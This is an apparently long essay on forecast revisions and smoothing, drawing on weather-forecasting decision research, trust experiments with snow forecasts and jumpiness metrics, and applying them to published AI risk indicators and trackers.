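In an invented example, going ahead in bad weather costs 100, cancelling on Friday costs 40 and cancelling on Thursday costs 30. Thursday's forecast is a 35% chance of bad weather. Under the ordinary rule, the organiser cancels at once, since 35% is above 30%. But if forecasts usually move a lot overnight, Friday's might have a one in four chance of being 80% and otherwise be 20%. The organiser would cancel at 80% and go ahead at 20%, so waiting costs 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 on average. That is less than 30, so the organiser should wait. If forecasts usually move little, and Friday's will be either 32% or 38%, the organiser will go ahead in both cases. Waiting then costs 35 on average, so it is better to cancel on Thursday. Thursday's forecast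 is the same in both scenarios, so the right decision depends on how much forecasts are usually revised.

Jewson and colleagues' main finding is that someone who can wait needs to know how large revisions usually are, which they cannot learn from a probability alone. For well-calibrated forecasts with normally distributed errors, the typical revision is √(s₂² − s₁²), where s₂ is the typical error of the earlier forecast and s₁ that of the later one. In their data for summer temperatures in Stockholm, the typical error was 4.21 degrees at 108 hours ahead and 3.79 degrees at 36 hours, so the forecast typically changed by about 1.8 degrees between the two. Users can therefore calculate the typical revision if a publisher gives its typical error for each lead time.

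Smoothing would distort this information. Suppose the publisher in the invented example had always moved its published forecast only a quarter of the way to its new best estimate. From 35%, its record would show moves to about 46% or 31%, when its best estimate had moved to 80% or 20%. An organiser who took that record at face value would estimate the cost of waiting at about 33 and cancel on Thursday for 30, although waiting for an unsmoothed forecast would cost 25.

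Jewson and colleagues tested their rule against three simpler ones: always decide on Thursday, always wait until Friday, or apply the ordinary rule on both days. On 10,000 simulated cases, none of the simpler rules beat it. On 2,760 real summer days in Stockholm between 1989 and 2018, their rule was usually best, but applying the ordinary rule twice did better for some combinations of costs. They attributed the difference between the simulated and real results mostly to the smaller sample. Their rule's advantage was largest when every option was reasonable, and it shrank when cancelling on Friday was so expensive that waiting made little sense.

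Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, had already applied similar reasoning to hurricanes. Their decision-maker might be a fleet commander in Norfolk, Virginia, who can order ships out of port before a storm. The order is costly and irreversible, and it becomes more expensive and less effective as the storm approaches. Every six hours, as new information arrives, the commander can prepare or wait. The ordinary rule is to prepare when the cost, C, is less than the expected loss, pL. In an earlier conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr subtract the value of waiting from pL, so the threat has to be more serious before the commander acts.

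To estimate that value, they built a simple model of storm movement from the tracks of 538 Atlantic cyclones between 1950 and 2002 (detailed in Lederer, 2008, *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*). Timely preparation cost a tenth of the loss it prevented. Planning for later forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 6% in Norfolk and up to 8% in Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the ordinary rule again at each update. The savings were highest for preparations that took between 24 and 60 hours. In 10,000 simulated storms, the new rule cut false alarms by about a quarter, but slightly more storms struck an unprepared target.

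Both decision-makers in this comparison had the same forecasts, so the whole saving came from a better rule for using them. The saving was modest, and someone who cares more about the rare case of being struck unprepared than about average cost might reasonably reject the rule.

The value of waiting depends on which step is irreversible. A commander cannot recover the resources used in a sortie, which is a reason to wait before preparing. Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, it cannot take the model back, so if it expects a large revision in a risk estimate, it has a reason to delay the release. This usually means keeping the precaution in place until the next reading.

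Richardson notes that both groups of researchers found that users have trouble getting information about forecast changes. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2025), in *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, propose simple measures for people who will never run a simulation. One is how often a later forecast is better than an earlier one, for example that a heavy-rain forecast made one day ahead is better than one made five days ahead nine times out of ten. An AI tracker could similarly publish how far its past estimates moved when it retested the same model.

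### Four alert rules on one series

Alert rules that reduce switching costs also delay warnings, and an invented series shows how different rules balance the two. An indicator has a danger threshold of 100, and its readings are 82, 95, 88, 104, 93, 108, 97, 116, 112 and 121. The danger is real from the fourth reading onwards. As before, protection costs 2 per period, exposure to danger costs 6 and each switch costs 1.

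Under the first rule, protection is on whenever the latest reading is at least 100. The second uses the mean of the last three readings. The third uses an exponentially smoothed value that starts at 82 and moves 30% of the way towards each new reading. The last has hysteresis, switching protection on at 100 and off only below 90. The harmless series in the final column runs 82, 95, 88, 104, 93, 91, 89, 87, and no danger arrives.

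| Alert rule | Periods protected | Periods exposed | Switches | Cost if danger is real | Cost if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 5 | 2 | 5 | 27 | 4 |
| Three-reading mean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Hysteresis | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 8 |

The columns for protection, exposure and switches refer to the dangerous series. Following the latest reading gives an alert on time, then cancels it twice, at 93 and at 97. The two false all-clears cost 12 and the five switches cost 5. Without switching costs, this rule would still total 22, compared with 14 for hysteresis. Most of the damage from the reversals therefore comes from leaving the user exposed.

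The three-reading mean first reaches 100 at the sixth reading, falls just short at the seventh and reaches it again at the eighth. Exponential smoothing never reverses its alert, but it doesn't give one until the eighth reading, by which time the user has been exposed for four periods. Hysteresis also switches only once, and at the right time, because it responds fully to the rise and slowly to the fall.

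That asymmetry adds cost when the scare is false. On the harmless series, hysteresis keeps the user protected for three periods and costs 8, while the two averaging rules do not respond to the single high reading and cost nothing. The two series are identical up to the fifth reading, so a user at that point cannot tell which one they are in, and the best rule depends on how often such scares turn out to be real. If a fraction q of them are real, hysteresis costs 8 + 7q on average and the three-reading mean costs 29q. Hysteresis costs less than the mean when q is above 4/11, or about 36%. Below that, the mean has the lowest cost of all the rules. Following the latest reading is never the lowest-cost rule at these values.

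The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of exposure. If exposure costs 30 per period, hysteresis is best even when only about one scare in twelve is real. If it costs 3, hysteresis is best only when at least two scares in three are real, and below that exponential smoothing has the lowest cost. On the dangerous series, the three rules without hysteresis all cost exactly 32 if each switch costs 2. The quicker rules do better below that switching cost, and the slower ones do better above it.

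The series is invented, and it favors hysteresis because the readings never fall below 90 after the danger begins. If the fifth reading were 89 instead of 93, hysteresis would cancel the alert for one period and its total would be 21, while the other totals would not change.

### Whether publishers should smooth

Jumps can cost users money, but that alone doesn't mean publishers should smooth. In the example, a user can cut the cost of the dangerous series from 27 to 15 by changing the alert rule, without any change to the published numbers. If the publisher instead prints the exponentially smoothed series, a user who applies hysteresis to it gets the alert at the eighth reading and pays 31. Smoothing removes the information that made the better rule work, unless the user knows the smoothing weight and can recover the original readings.

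The smoothing weight of 0.3 is too small here, because all nine readings after the first lie above the previous smoothed value. Exponential smoothing is the last section's filter with K fixed at this weight, so if the weight were right, a publisher could defend the smoothed series as its best estimate from noisy readings.

Smith describes a real case in which the remedy was to help the user without changing the forecast. An energy trader had to hold enough natural gas to meet the demand implied by an official weather forecast. When the forecast turned cold, the price rose and she might have to buy. If the forecast returned to normal the next day, the price fell and she sold, then bought the same gas back at a higher price when the cold returned. This "chasing the forecast" caused annual losses in the hundreds of thousands of pounds.

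Smith's group gave traders a screen that showed, for each coming day, whether the temperature was likely to end up outside an acceptable range around the current forecast. Green meant no reason to worry, red meant significantly warmer, and blue meant colder. The group set the lights using an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, and traders could choose how reliable an alert had to be. A trader who wanted to avoid selling too early might accept alerts that were right half the time, while a speculator might want fewer, more reliable ones. Smith reports that the tool reduced the losses but doesn't say by how much.

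If the screen could detect that the official figure was probably too low, that figure was not the best estimate, and some of the benefit in this case came from correcting it rather than from changing the rule. But smoothing would not have made the same correction, and it would have given an advantage to rival traders who could predict the next revision.

The strongest reply in favour of smoothing is that many users have no decision rule of their own. According to the US National Academies, formal decision methods are far more common among some groups of weather users than others. A minister or journalist who follows an AI indicator is unlikely to have calculated C/L and may simply act on the headline, so advising them to adopt hysteresis is not much help.

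The publisher can adopt a decision rule for its readers by printing its best estimate, unsmoothed, beside an alert level that follows a stated rule. At the fifth reading in the example, the page would show 93 and an alert still in force, with a note that the alert ends below 90. Readers without their own rule can follow the alert, while a company with unusual costs can use the number. Any single alert will suit some users badly because the right rule depends on each user's costs, but a smoothed number has the same defect and also hides the evidence.

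This doesn't help people who ignore the alert and react to the number, but smoothing can. At the original costs, someone who acts on every headline would do better with the three-reading mean unless more than two thirds of scares are real. Even for these readers, the case for smoothing is weaker when the danger is greater. If exposure costs 30 instead of 6, the mean is better only when fewer than about 13% of scares are real.

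## Experiments: how changed forecasts affect readers' trust and choices

One argument for smoothing is that people stop trusting a source that keeps revising its forecasts. Psychologists at the University of Washington have tested this claim in a series of experiments with snow forecasts.

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) ask whether forecasters lose more trust by changing a forecast or by getting it wrong. They cite a case from October 2016, when forecasters in western Washington warned of historic winds for a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but the forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. When the extreme winds did not arrive, critics around the country called the warning a gross exaggeration.

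### The school-closure task

Each participant advised schools on whether to close for a snowstorm expected on Wednesday. Monday's forecast gave the snowfall in inches, and Tuesday's either repeated the figure or changed it. Participants were told to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost 2 points whenever they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and at least six inches fell. Under the cost-loss rule, they should therefore have advised closing whenever the chance of six inches or more was above one third.

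After each forecast, participants wrote down how much snow they expected, along with the smallest and largest amounts that would not surprise them. They also rated their trust in the forecast on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Then they made their decision, found out how much snow had fallen and rated their trust again. They did this 24 times, each for a different school district.

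A forecast counted as consistent if Monday's and Tuesday's figures were identical, and as accurate if Tuesday's figure matched the snowfall exactly. If 6 inches fell, forecasts of 4 and then 6 inches were inconsistent but accurate, while two forecasts of 4 inches were consistent but inaccurate. In the trials that Burgeno and Joslyn analysed, inaccurate forecasts were always off by two inches and on the wrong side of the six-inch threshold. Half of the consistent forecasts and half of the inconsistent ones were inaccurate, so participants in this task could not judge a forecast's accuracy from its consistency.

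### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

In all three experiments, participants trusted changed forecasts less than steady ones and wrong forecasts less than right ones. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, which is a difference divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last four rows show average trust ratings after participants learned the outcome.

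| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Changes that crossed the six-inch line | half | half | all |
| Trust lost through inconsistency (d) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Trust lost through inaccuracy (d) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Steady and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Steady and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
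| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Burgeno and Joslyn think the most important comparison for forecasters is between a forecast that changed and proved right and one that stayed the same and proved wrong, because a forecaster who ignores better information risks issuing the second kind. The changed, correct forecasts scored 0.29 points higher in the first experiment and 0.19 points higher in the second. In the third, the difference was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

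Distrust also didn't build up over time. Each fictitious weather company issued six forecasts in a row and was either always steady or always changeable. If changes harm a company's reputation, trust in the changeable companies should have fallen over the six forecasts, but Burgeno and Joslyn found a significant trend in only one of 24 such runs. They suggest that participants blamed the individual forecast, not the company. Six forecasts is a short history, though, and a reader who has followed an AI tracker for two years may be less forgiving of changes.

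Burgeno and Joslyn describe an earlier experiment by Losee and Joslyn (2018), in which forecasts used words rather than numbers and changed between phrases such as a "dusting" of snow and "several inches". Participants again trusted consistent forecasts more, which makes it more likely that changes in a verbal risk statement would also reduce trust.

### When every change crosses the line

In the first two experiments, only half of the changes moved the forecast across the six-inch threshold. In the third, all of them did, so Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts always supported opposite decisions. The average penalty for a change rose to 0.35 points, from 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

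Most of that growth came from higher trust in "steady and right" forecasts, while trust in "changed and right" forecasts barely moved. Both types of trial used the same snowfall figures in all three experiments. Perhaps steady forecasts looked better next to others that kept reversing their implied advice, or perhaps the third group of students rated differently.

Burgeno and Joslyn wanted every change in the forecast to cross the threshold, so whenever a changed forecast was wrong, Monday's forecast had to match the snowfall. For example, the forecast might go from 4 inches to 6 inches, and then 4 inches of snow would fall. They regard this as a flaw because participants may have given such forecasts partial credit. But it also makes the experiment resemble the choice a publisher faces at a threshold, between an old figure and a new estimate, without being certain which is right.

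If the new estimate is right with probability r, the table gives the average trust that each choice would earn:

publish the change: 3.21r + 2.89(1 − r)

keep the old figure: 3.11r + 3.70(1 − r)

These are equal when r is about 0.89. A publisher that cared only about trust in this one forecast would therefore keep the old figure unless it was at least 89% sure of the new one. This break-even point is very uncertain because it depends on the 0.10-point lead. Within the margin of error, it could be as low as about 75%, or publishing the change might not lead to more trust at any level of confidence. This is weaker support for reporting every jump than Burgeno and Joslyn's own comparison, which in effect assumes that the new estimate is always right.

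Keeping an old forecast to gain that extra trust leaves readers worse off. Suppose the old forecast was 4 inches and the new estimate, 6 inches, has a 70% chance of being right. Participants trust the publisher about 0.17 points more if it keeps the old figure. But a participant who believes that figure stays open and loses 4.2 points on average, when closing would have meant losing only 2.

A publisher that often holds back its best estimate will be wrong more often than one that updates. These experiments could not capture that effect because the steady and changeable forecasts were designed to be equally accurate. Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier work in which people continued to distrust an inaccurate source long after its forecasts had improved. Ratings of one forecast at a time probably understate this loss of trust.

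Indicators built around a capability threshold are most like the third experiment, because their readers only see revisions that cross the threshold. Most revisions to a time horizon don't cross any reader's decision threshold. Revisions therefore probably reduce trust the most when a company announces only whether a model has reached the threshold. Publishing the underlying score as well wouldn't remove this loss of trust, because participants in the third experiment saw the figures in inches and still lost trust when a revision crossed the threshold. But it would let readers see when a model is close to the threshold and a revision is likely to cross it.

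### Trust before the outcome is known

Readers of AI risk indicators seldom learn the outcome, so the most comparable ratings are those that participants gave before they knew the snowfall. In these ratings, too, participants trusted steady forecasts more, with effect sizes of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39. Burgeno and Joslyn describe these effects as small, and as smaller than those measured after participants learned the outcome.

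In points on the scale, however, the penalties for a change were almost the same before readers learned the outcome (0.14, 0.19 and 0.32) and after (0.14, 0.20 and 0.35). The largest was about a third of a point on a six-point scale. The effect sizes differ mainly because they appear to be based on different measures of spread.

Readers cannot penalize a forecast for being wrong until they know the outcome. A weather service that smooths its forecasts is soon exposed, and the resulting loss of trust cancels much of what it gained by looking steady. An AI risk publisher that smooths may never be exposed, and until it is, it keeps the small reward for looking steady. Concern for reputation therefore gives an AI risk publisher less reason to report honestly than it gives a weather service.

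### What readers do with a changed forecast

Participants in the school-closure task treated the new forecast as a replacement for the old one, though nobody had told them that it was based on better information. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.79 to 0.85 inches, depending on the experiment, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by only 0.04 to 0.13. A publisher might also worry that a jump will confuse people or leave them clinging to the old number, but neither happened in this task.

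Participants also took a changed forecast as a sign of uncertainty. In the first experiment, the range of snowfall that would not surprise them averaged 3.53 inches after a change and 3.35 inches otherwise. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, they closed the schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't. At 7 inches the effect reversed slightly, and they closed the schools 91% of the time after a change and 95% otherwise. Smoothing would have hidden the changes that prompted the extra caution at 4 inches. That caution was sensible, because half of those forecasts preceded 6 inches of snow.

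People respond differently when two sources disagree at the same time, as AI trackers and forecasters often do. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) gave 349 students forecasts from two companies for the same day. The students settled on a figure close to the average of the two, leaning slightly towards the higher one. When the companies disagreed, the students again expected a wider range of outcomes, and they chose to close schools 63% of the time, compared with 57% when the companies agreed.

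Disagreement between the two companies' forecasts lowered students' trust from 3.11 to 2.95 before they knew the outcome and had no significant overall effect afterwards, whereas a wrong forecast lowered it by more than a full point. When a forecast was wrong, students trusted it more if the other company had disagreed with it. Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared them for an error. Disagreement also lowered students' average confidence in their own decisions from 3.27 to 2.93.

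These results suggest that publishers of AI risk indicators should make clear which figure is current. Readers who know that a new figure replaces an old one will mostly use the new one. If they see both figures and take them for separate opinions, they may average them, which would smooth the forecast even if the publisher didn't intend it.

### Larger revisions from a real storm

The changes in these experiments were small, usually two inches, and the researchers had chosen every number. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) ran a more realistic test with 130 pairs of forecasts from a storm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. They reversed the order of 19 pairs to get enough downward revisions. Revisions ranged up to eight inches in either direction. The task was otherwise much the same, and the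 analysis covered 398 students.

The researchers expected revisions to lower trust again, but trust rose slightly. Each extra inch of revision increased the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%. Each inch of error, however, increased the odds of a lower rating by about 15%.

Burgeno and Joslyn suggest as one explanation that revisions raised trust because the snowfall confirmed the trend. About 61% of the revisions were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the revised forecast predicted, so participants who expected the forecast to keep rising would have felt vindicated. But revisions also raised trust slightly before participants knew how much snow fell, although they could have learned the pattern over 130 trials. In the first of the 2020 experiments, trust was about the same whether the snowfall continued the trend or contradicted it.

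Another possibility is that the revisions mattered less to the decision, because only 31% of them crossed the six-inch line, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. This explanation fits the 2020 results, where the penalty was largest when every change crossed the line.

Burgeno and Joslyn's more general explanation is that people treat a revision as a rough estimate of uncertainty, so a later error seems less of a failure. In support of this, each inch of revision added 0.62 inches to the range of snowfall that participants expected, and revisions raised trust most when the forecast turned out to be more than three inches wrong. However, participants in the 2020 study also became less certain after a change, and they trusted the forecast less. The explanation can cover both studies only if large revisions affect trust differently from small ones.

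Easy decisions may account for some of the result. In this storm, large revisions tended to come with forecasts of heavy snow, which made it obvious that schools should close. Participants rated how far they trusted the forecast to help them decide, so they may have rated those forecasts higher. These explanations are hard to separate because all the forecasts came from one storm. I find the threshold explanation the most convincing, but the safest conclusion is that revisions don't always reduce trust.

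### Adding a probability

Half of the participants in the 2023 study also saw the chance of getting six inches or more, for example "4 inches of snow" with a 30% chance of at least six. Seeing this probability reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%. It also reduced the harm from errors and strengthened the positive effect of revisions.

The probabilities also improved decisions. Among participants who saw them, the odds of closing schools were 44 times higher when closing was the better choice than when it wasn't, compared with 23 times higher among the others. Revisions made participants close schools more often overall. Both signalled uncertainty, but the probabilities also helped participants see when closing was the better choice. A publisher who wants readers to know how uncertain an indicator is should state the uncertainty rather than leave readers to guess it from the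 jumps.

There is also evidence beyond changed forecasts that probabilities protect trust. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a road-salting experiment in which probabilities reduced the effect of errors, and work by LeClerc and Joslyn in which probabilities preserved trust better than a lower rate of false alarms did.

Probabilities may need to be reliable to have this effect. Half of the participants in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, between 30% and 60%, and these made no significant difference to trust. Six inches of snow fell half the time whatever the stated probability, so the probabilities didn't help participants predict the outcome. In 2023, the researchers adjusted some of the probabilities to match how often six inches fell. An AI forecaster can give a probability with each revision, but readers have little chance to learn whether these probabilities are reliable when there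 are few outcomes to check them against.

### Steadiness as a sign of skill

Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, explain why people might value steadiness. In an experiment described in an earlier version, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), 64 people estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the correct number was the same for both. Another 32 people each had to hire one of two estimators for a further task, knowing only how far apart each one's two estimates were. Three quarters of them hired the more consistent estimator.

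In a control group where nobody was hiring, people whose two estimates were close also tended to be more accurate, so choosing consistent estimators would have been sound. But when estimators knew that someone would be choosing between them, the average gap between their two estimates was only 17 letters, compared with 54 in the control group, and consistency was no longer significantly related to accuracy. Similarly, if readers reward publishers of AI risk indicators for steady numbers, unskilled publishers could smooth their revisions, and steadiness would no longer be a sign of skill.

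Falk and Zimmermann capture the incentive in a simple model. Someone makes the same choice between two options twice, and receives new evidence in between. Skilled people already know the right answer, so they never switch. A less skilled person finds that the new evidence favours switching, and the old choice now has a probability l, below one half, of being right. Let a right answer be worth 1, let β be the value of seeming skilled, and let α be the share of people who are skilled. Since only unskilled people would ever switch, switching reveals a lack of skill and costs β. Staying costs only β(1 − α), because observers can't tell who is skilled. The unskilled person therefore stays when

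l − β(1 − α) ≥ (1 − l) − β, or αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

If half of all people are skilled and the old choice has a 40% chance of being right, the person will stick with the old choice when they value seeming skilled at least 0.4 times as much as being right.

The model assumes that skilled people know the answer from the start. This is roughly true of counting letters, where nothing changed between the two estimates, but false of forecasting AI, where a skilled forecaster should revise after important news. A reader who takes such a revision as a sign of incompetence is applying a rule that suits tasks like counting letters.

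Committing to an estimate can also affect the forecaster's own judgment. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl and were given the average guess of an earlier group as a useful hint. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate used the hint less than those who hadn't, and earned less money as a result. An AI forecaster with a well-known published date may find it similarly hard to give new evidence its full weight.

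### Readers who expect the trend to continue

Some readers expect a revised probability to keep moving in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2018) studied this "trend effect" in *When probabilities change*. The effect persisted when participants thought about the reasons for the revision, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts.

Readers who expect a forecast to keep moving in the same direction are right if the publisher smooths its probabilities, and their extrapolation would undo some of the smoothing. If the publisher reports its honest probabilities, extrapolating is a mistake, and these readers would overreact to a jump from 20% to 60% by expecting a further rise.

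The school-closure participants showed little sign of this. In the first 2020 experiment, only about one in ten of their snowfall estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. But they were estimating snowfall, whereas Hohle and Teigen asked their participants about later forecasts. A person could expect tomorrow's forecast to be higher without acting on that expectation today.

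Publishers can weaken the effect by showing more history. It disappeared when Hohle and Teigen added an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, so that the forecasts went from 70% to 60% and back to 70%. An AI tracker whose estimates have moved in both directions could print the whole series beside each revision without making the estimates less accurate.

Hohle and Teigen also found that, when the event happened, participants judged a forecast that had fallen from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than a single forecast of 40%, even though the earlier 50% was closer to the outcome. A forecaster who fears this reaction has a reason to leave an AI risk estimate too high after reassuring evidence, or to avoid publishing an early estimate at all.

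### From snowstorms to AI risk

The participants in the school-closure experiments were psychology students from a single university. Burgeno and Joslyn point to evidence that students use probabilities in decisions about as well as the wider public, but none of the participants were ministers or safety engineers. The stakes were also small. In Su and colleagues' version, participants earned a dollar for every four points above 72, but the average final score was 72.28 and only about 30% earned a bonus.

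Participants got feedback much faster than readers of AI risk forecasts do. They learned the snowfall moments after deciding, then started again with a new storm, which may have taught them that Tuesday's forecast was usually closer than Monday's. Someone following forecasts of advanced AI can watch them change for years without learning which was best. Messori and colleagues propose measuring how often the later forecast proves better. This could help readers of AI forecasts, but few publishers could calculate it for AI milestones yet.

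The experiments tested forecasts, and readers may react differently to changing advice. Burgeno and Joslyn cite interviews after Hurricane Katrina suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders were one reason some African American residents decided to stay. They suspect that people are less tolerant of inconsistent instructions than of inconsistent forecasts. If so, this is another reason to apply hysteresis to an alert level but not to the number beside it.

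All these ratings measure what researchers call calculative trust, which is based on a source's competence and past performance, rather than relational trust, which depends on what people think of the source's intentions. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, draws a similar distinction and discusses the World Health Organization's early advice on face masks. In January 2020 the organisation told the public masks were of limited use, and in April it still advised against general use, partly to save supplies for health workers. Burgeno argues that by not giving this reason, the organisation exposed itself to later accusations of inconsistency and inaccuracy.

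Unlike a snow forecaster in a laboratory experiment, an AI company that revises its own risk statement just before a release has an obvious motive to mislead, so readers may distrust the company even if the new statement is accurate. They may be equally suspicious if they discover that a publisher withheld an increase in its risk estimate.

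## Weather centres: how often forecasts jump and what forecasters do about it

In the snow experiments, researchers chose which forecasts would jump. Weather centres' records show how often real forecasts jump, and whether the jumpy ones are less accurate.

### Measuring jumpiness

A useful measure has to separate a forecast that swings back and forth from one that moves steadily to a new value. In 2019 Griffiths and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology introduced the flip-flop index for this purpose. For n successive forecasts of the same event,

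flip-flop index = (sum of absolute revisions − range) / (n − 2)

where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. Suppose four successive forecasts of Saturday's temperature are 20, 26, 21 and 27 degrees. The revisions add up to 17 and the range is 7, which leaves an excess of 10 and an index of 5 degrees. The series 20, 22, 25, 27 has the same range, but its revisions add up to only 7, so its index is zero.

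Dividing by n − 2 gives the index the same maximum for series of any length. A series of n rain forecasts that alternates between 0% and 100% has n − 1 revisions of 100 points each. Subtracting the range, which is also 100 points, leaves 100 × (n − 2), so the index is always 100. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software *scores*, confirms the formula with a worked example. Seven forecasts of 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 degrees have revisions totalling 19 and a range of 10, and the software returns 9/5, or 1.8.

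Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, explain the index using the example of someone who will have a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and go to a museum otherwise. Each time the forecast crosses 40%, the plan changes. The excess is the number of crossings after the first, added up over all possible thresholds. In the jumpy temperature series, anyone with a threshold between 21 and 26 degrees changes plans three times. Two extra changes across five degrees give the excess of 10.

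The index does not penalize a single jump that lasts. A risk estimate that goes 20%, 60%, 60%, 60% scores zero, and so does a smoothed version that closes a quarter of the gap each time, rising from 20% to 30% and then 37.5%. Smoothing improves the score only when the jump later reverses. The series 20%, 60%, 20% scores 40 points, while the same smoothing turns it into 20%, 30%, 27.5%, which scores 2.5. But a forecast that stays at a wrong value also scores zero.

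Ruth and colleagues (2009) studied whether statistical corrections to model output made forecasts steadier. Their forecast convergence score measures how well successive forecasts of the same event settle as the event approaches.

An ensemble is harder to score because each forecast is a whole set of values. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, use a measure called divergence. For an old ensemble f and a new one g,

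d(f, g) = average gap between members of f and members of g − ½ × average gap within f − ½ × average gap within g

Suppose the two members of an ensemble put a storm at 0 and 100 km to the right of a reference line, and those of the next ensemble put it at 50 and 150 km. The average gap between old and new members is 75 km. The average gap within each ensemble is 50 km, counting each member's zero gap with itself. The divergence is the gap between the ensembles minus half the gap within each, or 75 − 25 − 25 = 25 km. If both members had been at 0 km and then both at 50 km, the divergence would have been 50 km. The ensemble mean shifts by 50 km in both cases, but the shift counts for less when the forecasts are spread out and overlap.

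Averaging the divergence over a whole sequence of forecasts measures its total movement. To isolate flip-flops, Richardson and colleagues divide the divergence between the first and last forecasts by the number of revisions, then subtract the result from that average.

### How often forecasts jump, and how far

How often forecasts jump depends on how a jump is defined. ECMWF's *Forecast inconsistencies* counts a change as a jump when it exceeds half the average change for the period, a low threshold that many ordinary revisions would exceed. Small reversals are also common. Hewson (2017), in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a training course for forecasters, points out that the third of three successive forecasts should reverse the previous change about half the time, as one would expect if past revisions don't help predict the next.

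Hewson explains that older weather forecasting systems responded less to new observations and were sometimes "playing catch up". Their successive forecasts were more likely to trend in one direction, and extrapolating the trend could improve a forecast. In Nordhaus's terms, these systems probably had a positive b, although nobody was smoothing their forecasts on purpose.

Ensemble averages jump less than single runs. In *“Jumpiness” of the ECMWF and Met Office EPS Control and Ensemble-Mean Forecasts*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson (2009) compared forecasts over Europe for 18 months and found that both centres' ensemble averages were steadier than their control runs, which start from each centre's best estimate of the current weather. But each ensemble average followed its own control run more closely than the two centres' forecasts followed each other. Zsótér and colleagues took this as a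 sign that both ensembles understated the uncertainty.

Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, examined forecasts of large-scale weather patterns over the Atlantic and Europe up to two weeks ahead. They found occasional large jumps between successive runs, and the biggest tended to occur seven to nine days before the date being forecast. They also warn that an apparent flip-flop in a single index can hide a more complicated change in the weather pattern.

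The 2024 study covers Atlantic storms from 2019 to 2021, as forecast by ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). It has 139 cases, each with at least six successive forecasts of where a storm would be at a given time. ECMWF's most extreme flip-flop was in its forecasts of Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana on 27 August 2020. The earliest forecasts put the likely landfall on the central and eastern Gulf coast. Between 22 and 24 August, successive runs alternated between the western and central Gulf coast, and later runs settled on the west. Laura came ashore at the eastern end of the range those later runs predicted.

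The other two centres' forecasts of Laura did not flip-flop in the same way. Only one of the 139 cases was exceptionally jumpy by the flip-flop measure at more than one centre. If the weather itself or gaps in the observations that all three centres use had caused the jumps, the centres' forecasts should have jumped together. Richardson and colleagues therefore suspect flaws in individual systems, or chance effects of having too few ensemble members. They suggest combining ensembles from several centres. Similarly, when one AI tracker jumps and others testing the same models don't, the tracker's own method is the first thing to check.

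NCEP's ensemble was the jumpiest until September 2020, when the centre introduced a new model, increased the ensemble from 21 members to 31 and widened its spread, which had been too narrow. After that, its total movement no longer differed significantly from that of the other two. An upgrade at the Met Office had a similar effect. Both centres became steadier by representing uncertainty better, without holding back revisions. An AI forecaster whose new estimates keep landing outside the previous interval may also be using intervals that are too narrow, and should try widening them before damping the estimates.

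Richardson and colleagues also calculated how much change users should expect. The ensemble's average position typically moves 80 to 90 km to one side or the other between a forecast for five days ahead and the update twelve hours later. At three days ahead, it moves about 50 km. A 70 km shift overnight in a hurricane forecast, five days before landfall, is therefore not unusual. Jewson and colleagues' organiser would need these figures to decide whether to wait.

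On average, the divergence between successive storm forecasts was about equal to the fall in forecast error from one to the next, although some individual sequences flip-flopped badly. The match was closest at short range, and for ECMWF it held at every range. Augenblick and Rabin's test checks for the same balance in probabilities.

### Whether a jumpy forecast is a worse one

Zsótér and colleagues found only a weak link between a forecast's jumpiness and its error, although people naturally trust a forecast less when it keeps changing. The storm study had a similar result. For ECMWF's storm forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation with error was 0.18 to 0.29 for the latest change and 0.45 to 0.67 for the ensemble's spread. The spread is therefore a better guide than the latest change to how far a forecast can be trusted.

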